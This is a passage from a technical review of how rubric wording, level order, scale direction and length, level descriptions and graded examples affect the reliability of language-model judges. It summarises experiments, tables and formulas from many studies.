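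| Task | Possible answers | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Factual correctness of a statement | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Better of two chatbot replies | A or B | 4.5 points |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

Models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also grouped the judges by developer. With this grouping, only the losses on coherence and factual correctness were reliably above 2 points, the smallest loss the researchers consider important in practice. On coherence, the loss ranged from 6.2 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 33.2 for Llama 3 8B, a much older and smaller model. Size alone did not predict the loss among three Qwen3 models.

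Rewording the rubric caused a loss of 18.1 points on coherence, the only task graded from 1 to 5, and 5.7 points on factual correctness, a yes/no question. Most of that difference comes from the number of levels. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged grades 4 and 5 into "high" and grades 1 to 3 into "low", the coherence loss fell to 7.4 points. A five-level scale has four boundaries that a score can cross, and most of the changes were by a single level, which an exact-match measure counts as a complete disagreement.

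The results depend on the paired instructions having the same meaning. Bellibatlu and colleagues used a program to check the templates, for instance that "yes" never meant opposite things in a pair, but nobody independently rated the pairs for equivalence. An earlier version of the benchmark, since withdrawn, had a template that reversed the meaning of yes and no, which inflated every judge's disagreement.

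Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, did have people check their paraphrases, and found a larger effect. They took the original prompts for six families of evaluation task, had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each, and tested all five wordings on GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2.5 and a Qwen3 model. With 12 datasets, this made 825 conditions. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for more than two sets of labels. Five runs of the same wording at a temperature near zero had a kappa of 0.89. Agreement across the five wordings was much lower. The paper's headline figure is 0.24, although its breakdown by task and judge averages 0.40.

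Paraphrase seems to affect human annotators less than models. Ten annotators who worked from the same varied instructions reached an agreement of 0.80, but Subasic and colleagues rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison is loose. They also cite an earlier study in which paraphrased guidelines lowered agreement between people only from 0.81 to 0.72. Repeated model runs of a single wording at a temperature of 0.7 had a kappa of 0.39, so random sampling lowered the models' agreement about as much as rewording did.

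The yes/no tasks were no steadier than the graded ones in this study. Their raw agreement was higher, but their kappa was lower, at 0.21 compared with 0.28. The subject of the question seems to matter more than the format. Averaged over the judges, kappa was 0.69 when they graded from 1 to 5 whether an answer followed from the evidence, but only 0.39 when they said yes or no to whether a chatbot's reply was interesting. A judge can check an answer against the evidence, while its verdict on a reply depends on what it takes "interesting" to mean.

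Rewording had little effect on how well the scores tracked human ratings overall. On the three datasets with public human ratings, the best of the five wordings had a correlation at most 0.02 higher than the original. But many individual scores depend on the wording, which a developer who validates a rubric only by its correlation with human ratings could easily miss. The wording can also change which model ranks first. When Subasic and colleagues ranked four models on answers to factual questions, 43.3% of rank positions changed between wordings, though on one set of dialogues the ranking never changed. Each test used only 100 samples, so closely matched models could easily swap places.

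### Order, labels and direction of the levels

Changing the order or labels of a rubric's levels can change scores even when every sentence stays the same. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using five-level rubrics on four benchmarks. The judges were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Small and two Qwen3 models, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Listing the levels in descending or random order instead of from 1 to 5 changed between 19% and 46% of scores. Replacing the digits with letters or Roman numerals changed between 16% and 52%.

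Those percentages overstate the effect, because Li and colleagues did not rerun the original prompt to measure how much scores vary when the rubric stays the same. Scores that did change shifted by only 1.0 to 1.3 levels on average. As with paraphrases, the correlation with human ratings barely changed. For GPT-4o on one benchmark, it was 0.567 with the original rubric and between 0.563 and 0.595 with the four altered ones.

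The order of the levels matters partly because judges favour certain places in a list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) measured this with six open-weight judges by presenting each five-level rubric in ten orders, chosen so that every level appeared twice in every place. A judge unaffected by position would choose each place 20% of the time, whatever the quality of the texts. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite preference, choosing the first place 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B chose all five places almost equally often.

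The direction of the preference varies by model, so no single order is safe for every judge. Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. Writing the levels as prose instead of a list strengthened the preference by about a fifth, and adding a worked example for each end of the scale weakened it by about a third.

Averaging over several orders improved agreement with human ratings more than repeating the same order. Three orders captured 70% of the gain from all ten, while ten runs with the same order captured only 8%, because those runs were nearly identical at temperature zero. Agreement improved mainly for judges that had a strong preference to begin with.

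The order also affected which text won. When Xu and colleagues averaged scores over ten orders instead of using only the usual order, the top-ranked of four candidate texts changed for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may come from breaking ties, since whole-number scores tie much more often than averages.

When a prompt covers several criteria at once, their order can also affect the scores. Xu and colleagues found that a criterion's position in the list significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. In the most extreme case, one criterion's average score differed by 0.80 points on a five-point scale between its best and worst positions. These were graded scores, but position may also affect how often a judge flags a behaviour when it looks for nine in one call, as in Spiral-Bench.

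The direction of the scale is another arbitrary choice. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, an audit from November 2026, reversed the numbers so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, and left the descriptions alone. A reversed score $s$ on a five-point scale converts back to $6 - s$. Seven judges scored texts from five benchmarks once with the reversed scale and twice with the normal one, which gives a baseline for noise. These are some of the results for summaries:

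| Judge | Same score, normal scale twice | Same score, normal and reversed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 25 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 17 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 8 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4 points |

Reversal causes about four times as large a loss for Gemma 4 as for GPT-5.4, though the two would look equally robust without the baseline. Across all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the loss ranged from 0 to 33 points and exceeded 2 points in 30 of them. The 33-point loss came from a ten-point scale, on which exact matches are harder.

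The loss also varied by criterion. For six of the seven judges, the loss on summaries was smallest for factual consistency, which a judge can check against the article, and largest for coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges rely more on the numbers when a criterion gives them nothing external to check. Their data include exceptions, such as a large loss for safety, whose criteria are fairly explicit.

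Averaging the normal score with the converted reversed score improved agreement with human ratings of individual texts in 13 of 14 cases, but never raised the rank correlation by more than 0.04.

### New numbers and longer instructions

Changing the rating scale goes further than a paraphrase but doesn't add a new criterion. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 or so for toxicity, using four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. They converted every score to the 1-to-7 scale and compared the averages with human ratings.

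Changing only the scale moved a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points, with the largest change in toxicity ratings. The average change was 0.19 points for toxicity and 0.06 for sentiment, and the toxicity figure fell to 0.07 without the −3 to 3 scale. On that scale, judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because they read zero as "neutral". A harmless sentence should get −3, but a judge that gives it a 0 has put it in the middle of the scale, equivalent to a 4 out of 7. Sentiment has a neutral midpoint, so this scale causes less trouble there. Longer prompts that explained the scores reduced the error.

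In the second task, the judges saw 600 difficult exam questions, each with the correct answer and a model's answer, and gave a yes/no verdict on whether the model was right. They were correct 96.5% of the time on average. Prompt length hardly affected their accuracy, but it did affect the type of error they made. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong answers marked correct. Leniency was 81.3% with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long one that added rules, a procedure and more examples.

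The drop sounds like a transformation, but it concerns few answers. With an accuracy of 96.5%, a judge makes 21 errors on 600 answers.

| Prompt | Wrong answers marked correct | Right answers marked wrong | Effect on the number marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 17 | 4 | 13 too many |
| Long | 11 | 10 | 1 too many |

The number of answers marked correct falls by 12, or 2% of the total. In the experiment, changing the prompt length altered 2.5% of verdicts on average, and changing how much the model reasoned altered 2.0%. The changes caused by reasoning effort largely cancelled out, leaving leniency almost the same, while longer prompts made nine of the ten judges stricter. One weakness of the accuracy and leniency figures is that Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the correct label from the judges' own consensus wherever at least 90% of the judge designs agreed.

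### When the criterion itself changes

A judge that answered "no" to every item in JudgeSense's factual task would give the same answers however the prompt was paraphrased, so researchers also need to change the meaning of a criterion and check whether the verdict changes accordingly.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed criteria from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which clinicians wrote specific criteria for replies to health questions. They sampled 1,000 conversations, had the model Mistral 7B reverse the meaning of one criterion for each, and inspected the results by hand. A single judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then decided whether replies by two models, Gemma and Llama, met the original criterion and whether they met the reversed one.

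| Verdicts on the original and reversed criterion | Gemma's replies | Llama's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Different, as expected | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Not met" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| "Met" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Bagaria and colleagues count every unchanged verdict as a failure, which may be too harsh. If a criterion requires the reply to name the correct dose of a drug and the reversed one requires it to name an incorrect dose, a reply that names no dose meets neither, so "not met" is the right verdict both times. This can't happen if the reversed criterion is the exact negation of the original, but often it isn't. Nearly all of the unchanged verdicts in the table were "not met", which fits this explanation but also fits a judge that returns "not met" for almost everything.

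A second test avoids the problem by keeping the criterion fixed. Mistral 7B wrote one reply meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it, and the judge evaluated both. In 493 valid pairs, the judge passed only the good reply 37.7% of the time, passed only the bad one 17.8% of the time, and gave both the same verdict 44.4% of the time. Mistral may not always have written what the researchers asked for, but a judge that follows the criterion should rarely pass only the reply meant to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is a small model, far behind those that developers use in late 2026, so its failure rates are weak evidence of how often newer judges fail. However, Chen and colleagues found that steady judges responded poorly to real changes in quality, which suggests that the problem is not confined to this model.

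### Where the wording enters each method

In a band score, a new wording moves the boundaries between levels. Suppose the flattery rubric describes level 3 as "praise that crowds out criticism" and a developer changes this to "praise that softens criticism". Less flattery is now enough for a 3, so the boundary between levels 2 and 3 has moved down. Item response theory, which Choi, Park and colleagues apply to model judges, has a standard formula for ordered scores:

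$$P(\text{score} \geq k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b_k)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is how flattering the text is, $b_k$ is the boundary below level $k$, and $a$ is how sharply the judge distinguishes texts on either side of it. With $a = 4$, moving the boundary below level 3 from 2.5 to 2.2 has these effects:

| Flattery in the text ($\theta$) | Chance of a 3 or 4, old wording | Chance of a 3 or 4, new wording |
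|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2% | 6% |
| 2.4 | 40% | 69% |
| 3.5 | 98% | 99% |

When rewording the rubric moves a boundary, it mainly affects the scores of texts near that boundary. The change in a collection's average score therefore depends on how many of its texts are near it. Fitting the formula separately to the scores from each wording shows which boundary moved, while comparing averages shows only that scores went up.

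In a count, a new wording moves the definition of an instance. If the judge flags utterance $i$ with probability $p_i$ under the old definition and $p_i'$ under the new one, the expected count changes by

$$\Delta = \sum_i (p_i' - p_i)$$

In the earlier example of a 20-utterance conversation, the expected count was 6.04. If a reworded definition raises the chance of a flag on each of the four borderline remarks from 50% to 80%, the expected count rises to 7.24. That increase of 1.2 is about the size of the noise between runs for one conversation. Averaging over 100 such conversations reduces the noise to about 0.1 flags but leaves the increase at 1.2. The increase is larger in a longer conversation with more borderline remarks.

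None of these studies reworded the definition of a behaviour and recounted it utterance by utterance, so the size of such shifts in practice has to be inferred. The yes/no tasks allow a rough estimate. If rewording changed each of 20 verdicts as often as it changed those on factual correctness in JudgeSense, about 1.1 flags per conversation would change. Changes in opposite directions would cancel out in the total, but not in the list of flagged utterances. Vaugrante and Hagendorff got stricter verdicts from longer prompts, which suggests that changes can also go mostly one way. Like Bellibatlu and colleagues, they asked about factual accuracy. Flattery is more open to interpretation, so these figures may be too low for it.

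Using the same rubric for two chatbots partly protects the comparison from changes in wording, because a broader definition of flattery raises both counts. It doesn't protect the comparison if one chatbot makes more of the newly included remarks than the other. For example, counting polite compliments as flattery would raise the count much more for a chatbot that opens every reply with "Great question" than for one whose flattery is rare but extreme.

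Averaging over several wordings is a sensible remedy only when they all mean the same thing. If they define the behaviour differently, the average doesn't match any of the definitions. Someone has to decide, for example, whether "Great question" is flattery and write the decision into the rubric.

### Using disagreement to repair the wording

van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, looked for such undecided cases by comparing model answers with expert ones. They used a checklist of 21 yes/no items on how well a study reports its statistical methods, with the number of yes answers as the total. Five models, including GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3 70B, applied it to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress that experts had already assessed.

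Agreement varied widely between items. On one item, the models matched the experts only about 10% of the time. Random guessing would match about half the time, so the models and the experts must have understood the item differently in nearly every study. If the models' errors on that item all went in the same direction, they alone would move the average total by 0.9 points out of 21.

Van der Kuil and colleagues then rewrote the checklist according to four rules, after consulting eight experts:

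- Replace vague terms with something a reader can observe.
- Split items that ask two questions at once, such as whether a study identified confounders and controlled for them.
- Remove follow-up items that apply only if an earlier answer was yes.
- Ask only about what a paper can be expected to state.

Both raw and chance-corrected agreement between models and experts improved after the revision. When the checklist kept only the items with high agreement, the models' total scores often ranked the studies in the same order as the experts' totals.

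The experts had answered the original items, and van der Kuil and colleagues matched those answers to the revised items. The improvement therefore shows that the new wording brought the models closer to the experts' reading of the original items, but experts might answer the revised items differently. The studies of post-traumatic stress had also guided the revision, so some improvement on them was to be expected.

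The same procedure could improve the definitions in a behaviour count, although van der Kuil and colleagues tested it only on a checklist. Their first two rules are easy to apply. "Flatters the user" could become "praises the user's abilities or character without giving a reason", with a separate item for praise that replaces advice. The rule against conditional items is harder to apply to a failure such as unwanted advice, because giving advice is a failure only if the user did not ask for it.

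## Do written descriptions of each score level improve agreement?

A developer can tell a judge a little or a lot about what each score means. The four-level flattery scale from the job application example could take any of these three forms:

| Bare numbers | One-word labels | Full descriptions, with a test at each boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The reply contains no praise without a reason. |
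| 2 | Mild | The judge can quote praise without a reason, but the reply also names a specific weakness in the user's work. |
| 3 | Strong | The judge can quote such praise and the reply names no weakness, but it still gives some advice. |
| 4 | Extreme | The judge can quote such praise, and the reply names no weakness and gives no advice. |

With bare numbers, each judge has to set its own boundary between a 2 and a 3. Labels help a little, but one judge may call "strong" what another calls "mild". With full descriptions, the score depends on whether the text contains praise without a reason, names a weakness, or gives advice. The reply about the letter gets a 2 because it praises the user's rare gift for words but also corrects two spelling mistakes. Behaviourally anchored scales for appraising staff use the same idea.

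### Taking the descriptions away

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) removed parts of a judge's instructions and measured the effect. They used BIGGEN-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended tasks with hand-written criteria. The full prompt contains a criterion, a description of each level from 1 to 5, and a reference answer that deserves a 5. Two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, scored each answer five times at temperature 1. The table gives the correlation between the judge's average score and human scores, with alpha across the five runs in brackets.

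| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.666 (0.908) | 0.641 (0.806) |
| No reference answer | 0.638 (0.921) | 0.581 (0.824) |
| No criterion or level descriptions | 0.591 (0.909) | 0.555 (0.807) |
| None of the three | 0.487 (0.896) | 0.346 (0.758) |

For both judges, agreement fell more when the prompt lacked the specific criterion and level descriptions than when it lacked the reference answer. But the table doesn't show the effect of the level descriptions alone, because the prompt without them also replaced the specific criterion with a general request to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth.

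A second test kept the criterion and removed only some of the descriptions. The correlation with human scores was highest when the prompt described only levels 1 and 5, though describing all five levels worked almost as well. Yamauchi and colleagues suggest that developers reconsider whether they need descriptions of the middle levels.

GPT-4o's scores were practically as consistent across repeated runs with the criterion as without it, so measuring consistency would not have revealed the drop in their correlation with human scores.

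With the full prompt, asking GPT-4o to reason before scoring barely changed the correlation, which was 0.664 without reasoning and 0.666 with it. With none of the three aids, reasoning raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487, still far below the 0.664 that GPT-4o reached with the full prompt and no reasoning.

Reference answers carry a risk, because a judge may rely on a wrong one. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark answers to 1,151 physics questions from school exams and textbooks. They compared the average of the models' marks with the human mark. The average error was 12.7% of the available marks when the models had no solution and 8.3% when they had the correct one. It rose to 31.6% when they had a deliberately false solution, which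 might have a wrong sign or power of ten.

The same study gives some support for describing only the ends of a scale. Three of the models scored 1,400 scientific plots from 0 to 5. Their instructions described only a 5 (correct and clear, with sensible axes, units and labels) and a 0 (blank, irrelevant or unreadable). The models' scores had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 with human scores. The researchers did not test fuller descriptions on the plots, so the result shows only that two descriptions can be enough for a task with visible signs of quality.

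### Choosing the number of levels

A longer scale allows finer distinctions, but it also has more boundaries to describe. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items, drawn equally from six benchmarks, on three scales. The models ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers then compared each item's average human and model scores.

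| Scale | Intraclass correlation | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Overall, people's and models' scores matched most closely on the 0-to-5 scale, but its lead over 0 to 100 is small for a sample of 150 items. On MT-Bench, however, agreement was highest on the 0-to-10 scale (0.570, compared with 0.517 on 0 to 5). On STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are, it was highest on 0 to 100 (0.928, compared with 0.905 on 0 to 5). With only 25 items from each benchmark, these exceptions could easily be due to chance.

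Li and colleagues tested different score ranges, not different numbers of levels. They allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater who used one decimal place had 51 possible scores between 0 and 5. The experiment therefore does not show that six levels work better than 11 or 101. Most of their prompts listed qualities to consider without describing any score level. The MT-Bench prompt came closest, labeling five ranges of scores from "Poor" to "Excellent".

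The choice of scale mattered most for open-ended tasks. On a much larger set of items, the researchers converted each model's scores on the three scales to a common range and compared them. The intraclass correlation averaged 0.958 for moral judgements but 0.740 for MT-Bench answers. A developer who changes the scale for open-ended tasks can't expect converted old scores to match new ones.

The pooled correlation of 0.853 also hides large differences between benchmarks. On the 0-to-5 scale, MT-Bench had the lowest intraclass correlation of the six benchmarks, even though the average gap between its human and model scores was the smallest, at 8.5% of the scale. This is probably because the MT-Bench answers varied little in quality, which lowers the intraclass correlation.

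If a scale has level descriptions, the number of levels also depends on how many differences the developer can describe. A developer can easily write three tests to separate levels of flattery, but nobody could describe the difference between a score of 62 and a score of 63.

### Quoting the words that earn a higher score

A full description helps little if the judge can't check it against the text. Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) ran into this problem in *Rolling With Resistance* while training language models to act as counsellors in motivational interviewing. They studied replies to clients who argue against change, for instance by insisting that their drinking is normal. A counsellor can fail such a client by dropping the subject or by arguing, so the judge gave each reply separate scores from 0 to 3 for goal persistence (keeping the conversation on the change the client came to discuss) and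 relational attunement (understanding the client's position and respecting their freedom to choose).

The original rubric already described every level of goal persistence. A reply got a 0 for abandoning the direction of the session, a 1 for drifting passively, a 2 for maintaining the direction implicitly, and a 3 for also giving the client an opening to explore the change further. Two judges from different model families scored 310 replies with this rubric. Their kappa on whether a reply deserved at least a 2 was only 0.33, and one judge was consistently harsher. The weak point was the boundary between a 1 and a 2, because a sympathetic reply that never mentions drinking could fit either description.

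The revised rubric has the judge answer three questions in order:

1. Does the reply abandon the direction of the session, for instance by agreeing that change is unnecessary? If so, it gets a 0.
2. Can the judge quote specific words that keep the subject of change alive? If not, it gets a 1, however warm it is.
3. Does the reply also open a concrete next step? If so, it gets a 3, and otherwise a 2.

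With this version, kappa on the same boundary was 0.60 across 491 replies. Weighted kappa on the whole scale went from 0.45 to 0.73.

The quotation rule may not explain all of the improvement, because the revision also introduced the fixed order of questions. The two sets of replies also came from different pools, and the pool clearly affects agreement. On the attunement scale, whose wording did not change, weighted kappa fell from 0.86 in the first set to 0.74 in the second. This makes it less likely that the second set was easier to score, but a proper test would apply both rubrics to the same replies.

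Chen and colleagues then asked three people, each with two years of counselling training, to score 96 replies. The instructions gave them the level descriptions in plain language but apparently did not require them to quote.

| Who is compared | Goal persistence | Relational attunement |
|---|---|---|
| The two model judges | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Two human coders, average of three pairs | 0.13 | 0.42 |
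| Model judge and the median human score | 0.38 | 0.54 |

On goal persistence, two coders agreed fairly well (weighted kappa 0.65), but the third agreed with them slightly less than expected by chance. The third coder gave high marks to replies that pushed the client, and the researchers think this coder confused persistence with pushiness. The confusion is understandable, since the judge's own rubric allows a reply that lectures the client to score a 3. Even so, the judge agreed with this coder least of all (weighted kappa 0.06).

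One of the study's examples suggests how much the new rubric still leaves to interpretation. A client explains that they spread five or six beers over a whole evening, and the counsellor model calls this a good point, saying that the pattern of drinking matters, not the total. The judge gave the reply a 2 for goal persistence. The reply contains words about drinking that can be quoted, but it also accepts the client's excuse, and replies that do so get a 0 under the first question.

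The researchers also checked the scales against experts' ratings of whole counselling sessions. Human counsellors' replies averaged 1.56 for attunement in good sessions and 0.49 in poor ones. For goal persistence, replies from poor sessions scored slightly higher (1.95, compared with 1.66). This fits the idea that bad counsellors pursue the goal by arguing, but it means that only the attunement scale has outside evidence of validity, while the wording that raised agreement was on the goal persistence scale.

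### Fixing the rubric in advance

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a method that combines the demand for evidence with two other measures. First, a language model turns a written rubric into fixed instructions, which contain the qualities to score, a checklist, descriptions of the boundaries between scores, and rules on evidence. A program stores them with a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word, and the judge uses the same version for every text.

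In the second step, the judge marks each checklist item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present. It also copies supporting quotations from the text, and a program checks that they really appear there. If $C_k$ is the set of checklist items for quality $k$ and $d_j$ is the mark for item $j$, the judge has awarded this share of the available points:

$$\mu_k = \frac{\sum_{j \in C_k} d_j}{2\,|C_k|}$$

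Marks of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 on five items give 6 points out of 10, or 0.6. On a scale from 1 to 6, that becomes a 4.

The third step adjusts the scores to the habits of human markers, using 200 texts that people have already scored. A regression combines the judge's results for a text into a single number $z$. The program then finds the human score at the same percentile:

$$\hat{y} = F_Y^{-1}\big(F_Z(z)\big)$$

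$F_Z(z)$ is the share of the 200 texts whose combined number is no higher than $z$, and $F_Y^{-1}$ gives the human score at the same percentile. If a new essay's number is higher than 90% of the others and the 90th percentile of the human scores is a 5, the essay gets a 5. This conversion removes leniency or harshness, but it can't correct a wrong ranking, because a text with a higher $z$ never gets a lower score.

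Hong and colleagues tested RULERS on school essays, summaries, essays by learners of English, and sentences that models generated from structured data. The table gives quadratic weighted kappa between GPT-4o mini's scores and human scores. "Adjustment" means the third step.

| Method | School essays | Summaries | Learners' essays | Data to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct score | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
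| One direct score, with adjustment | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| RULERS without the fixed rubric | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| RULERS without evidence | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| RULERS without matching percentiles | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Full RULERS | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

A direct score normally has no access to the 200 human scores. The second row shows that giving it the same adjustment as RULERS closes about a third of the gap between them on the two sets of essays and more than half on the other tasks. The rest of the gain must come from the checklist, the fixed rubric and the evidence.

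Removing the evidence lowered kappa in all four cases, by 0.02 to 0.05. These drops are small compared with their standard errors, so it is uncertain how much the evidence adds.

With two Llama 3.1 models as judges, a simpler checklist method called CheckEval agreed better with human scores on the summaries than RULERS did (0.26 and 0.46, compared with 0.21 and 0.45). RULERS also needs enough human scores. With 100 instead of 200, an adjusted direct score from GPT-4o mini did better than RULERS on the summaries. All the judges in these tests are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, which may need less help to apply a rubric.

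The researchers also tested RULERS with a paraphrased rubric and with one in reverse order. Its weighted kappa with human scores stayed fairly stable, while the kappa of methods that gave the judge the raw rubric generally shifted more. The difference was smaller for the data-to-text task, which has a short, simple rubric. This is a lenient test of stability because overall agreement with people can stay the same while many individual scores change, as the paraphrase tests on other judges showed.

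Fixing a rubric in advance prevents the judge from reinterpreting it for every text, but it doesn't ensure that the fixed interpretation is right. When GPT-4o converted the summary rubric three times, it kept the same qualities and always produced 20 checklist items. The number of items that required a quotation from a single sentence averaged 11.7, with a standard deviation of 7.2, so the three versions required very different evidence, and RULERS keeps whichever version it gets.

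### Example answers

Developers can also give the judge texts that people have already scored. Yeadon and colleagues tried this with 60 scripts of five short physics essays each. Five people had scored each script out of 100. The researchers gave five models five of the scripts as examples, chosen from across the range of human marks, and the models marked the other 55. The table describes the average of the models' marks.

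| Instructions | Average error in marks | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Guidance on content | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Guidance and graded examples | 3.2 | 0.03 |

The graded examples cut the error by three quarters but did not help the models tell better scripts from worse ones. The models marked far too harshly before seeing the examples. The examples taught them roughly what marks were typical, and their marks then clustered near the human average.

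The human markers barely agreed on the ranking either. The average rank correlation between two of them was 0.054, and only 3.5% of the variance in their marks came from differences between scripts. This makes the small error much less impressive. Individual human marks had a standard deviation of 6.1, or a variance of about 37. If the marks of five people are averaged, the variance between scripts is roughly

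$$0.035 \times 37 + \frac{0.965 \times 37}{5} \approx 8.4$$

which is a standard deviation of 2.9. For marks with a normal distribution, the average distance from the mean is then about 2.3. A marker who gave every script the overall human average, without reading any of them, would therefore have a smaller error than the five models with their examples.

Examples may help more on other tasks. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that showing a judge human-rated answers on community health improved its scores in a way rescaling could not match, but the resulting correlation was only 0.184.

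### Why judges can agree more without being more accurate

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether a clearer rubric makes judges agree more with people or only with each other. Their five judges included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. An editor model with no access to human scores split each rubric into clauses and rewrote the ones on which the judges disagreed most. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

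On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha between the judges from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the other clauses had little effect. But the judges' agreement with the experts did not improve. The rank correlation between the judges' average score and the expert ratings changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On two other benchmarks, one of medical conversations and one of general dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved by the standards Han and Kim had set in advance.

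A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of the text's true quality, an error that all judges share, and an error of the judge's own, and that these three parts are independent. With variances $\sigma_q^2$, $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the correlation between two judges and the correlation between one judge and the true quality are

$$r_{\text{judges}} = \frac{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_s^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}, \qquad r_{\text{quality}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

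Suppose that under a vague rubric, real differences in quality contribute 0.4 to the variance in scores, errors the judges share contribute 0.1, and each judge's own errors contribute 0.5. A developer then adds descriptions of each score level, which reduce the variance from the judges' own errors to 0.3. If the descriptions lead every judge to the same mistaken reading, the variance from shared errors may grow to 0.3.

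| Rubric | Two judges | One judge and true quality | Average of five judges and true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Clear, but with a mistaken reading | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Clear, with no new shared error | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The judges agree with each other most when they use the mistaken reading, although it makes no single judge more accurate. It makes the average of five judges less accurate, because averaging reduces errors that judges make independently but not errors they share. A developer who chose between the two clear rubrics by agreement alone would choose the one with the mistaken reading.

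Shared errors can arise because some parts of good writing are much easier to define than others. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three students of Korean language and literature scored 30 essays on 16 criteria. The readers were human, but a model judge would face the same rubric. Essays by four language models beat essays by school students by an average of 18.35 points out of 100, and spelling and formal style accounted for 44.7% of that gap. The rubric gives full marks for spelling if fewer than 1% of words contain errors, and every reader gave every model essay full marks on that criterion.

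The students' essays had the highest average for creative content and natural Korean phrasing, but the readers hardly agreed on either. The intraclass correlations for a single reader were 0.19 and 0.09, compared with 0.61 for the total score. Defining score levels by a count didn't always improve agreement. For creative wording, the rubric awards 10 points for at least two instances, 5 for one and 0 for none, but readers still had to decide which phrases were creative, and the correlation was only 0.16.

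Readers also gave scores between two printed levels in 47 of 1,440 cases, and Park and Han note that the rubric doesn't explain what such scores mean. Software can restrict a model judge to the printed levels, but the judge's choice may be just as uncertain when a text fits none of them.

The flattery scale with boundary tests can also produce agreement on a bad score. In the second bakery conversation, praise replaces advice about the lease only near the end. If any earlier reply mentions a weakness in the plan, the whole conversation scores a 2 under the tests. Judges would have little reason to disagree, and they would all miss the bad advice about the lease. With the looser description "praise in place of advice", some judges would probably give it a 4. The developer could keep the tests but apply them to each reply and report the highest score, which would catch the problem.

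## Which method agrees better with expert judges?

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND measured how closely a model judge's grades matched those of experts under different rubrics. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, they tested five methods on four collections that experts had already graded: 235 school essays, 596 replies to harmful requests, 48 answers to specialist biology questions, and the records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier. The judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, a smaller version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all far less capable than the best models of late 2026.

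- The single rubric gives a band score. The judge reads the whole text and picks a level on a scale that describes each level.
- In criteria decomposition, another model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria. The judge scores these, and a program combines the scores with weights tuned on 85 examples that a model wrote.
- In the list-of-items method, the judge answers yes or no to one required item at a time, and a program adds up the yeses.
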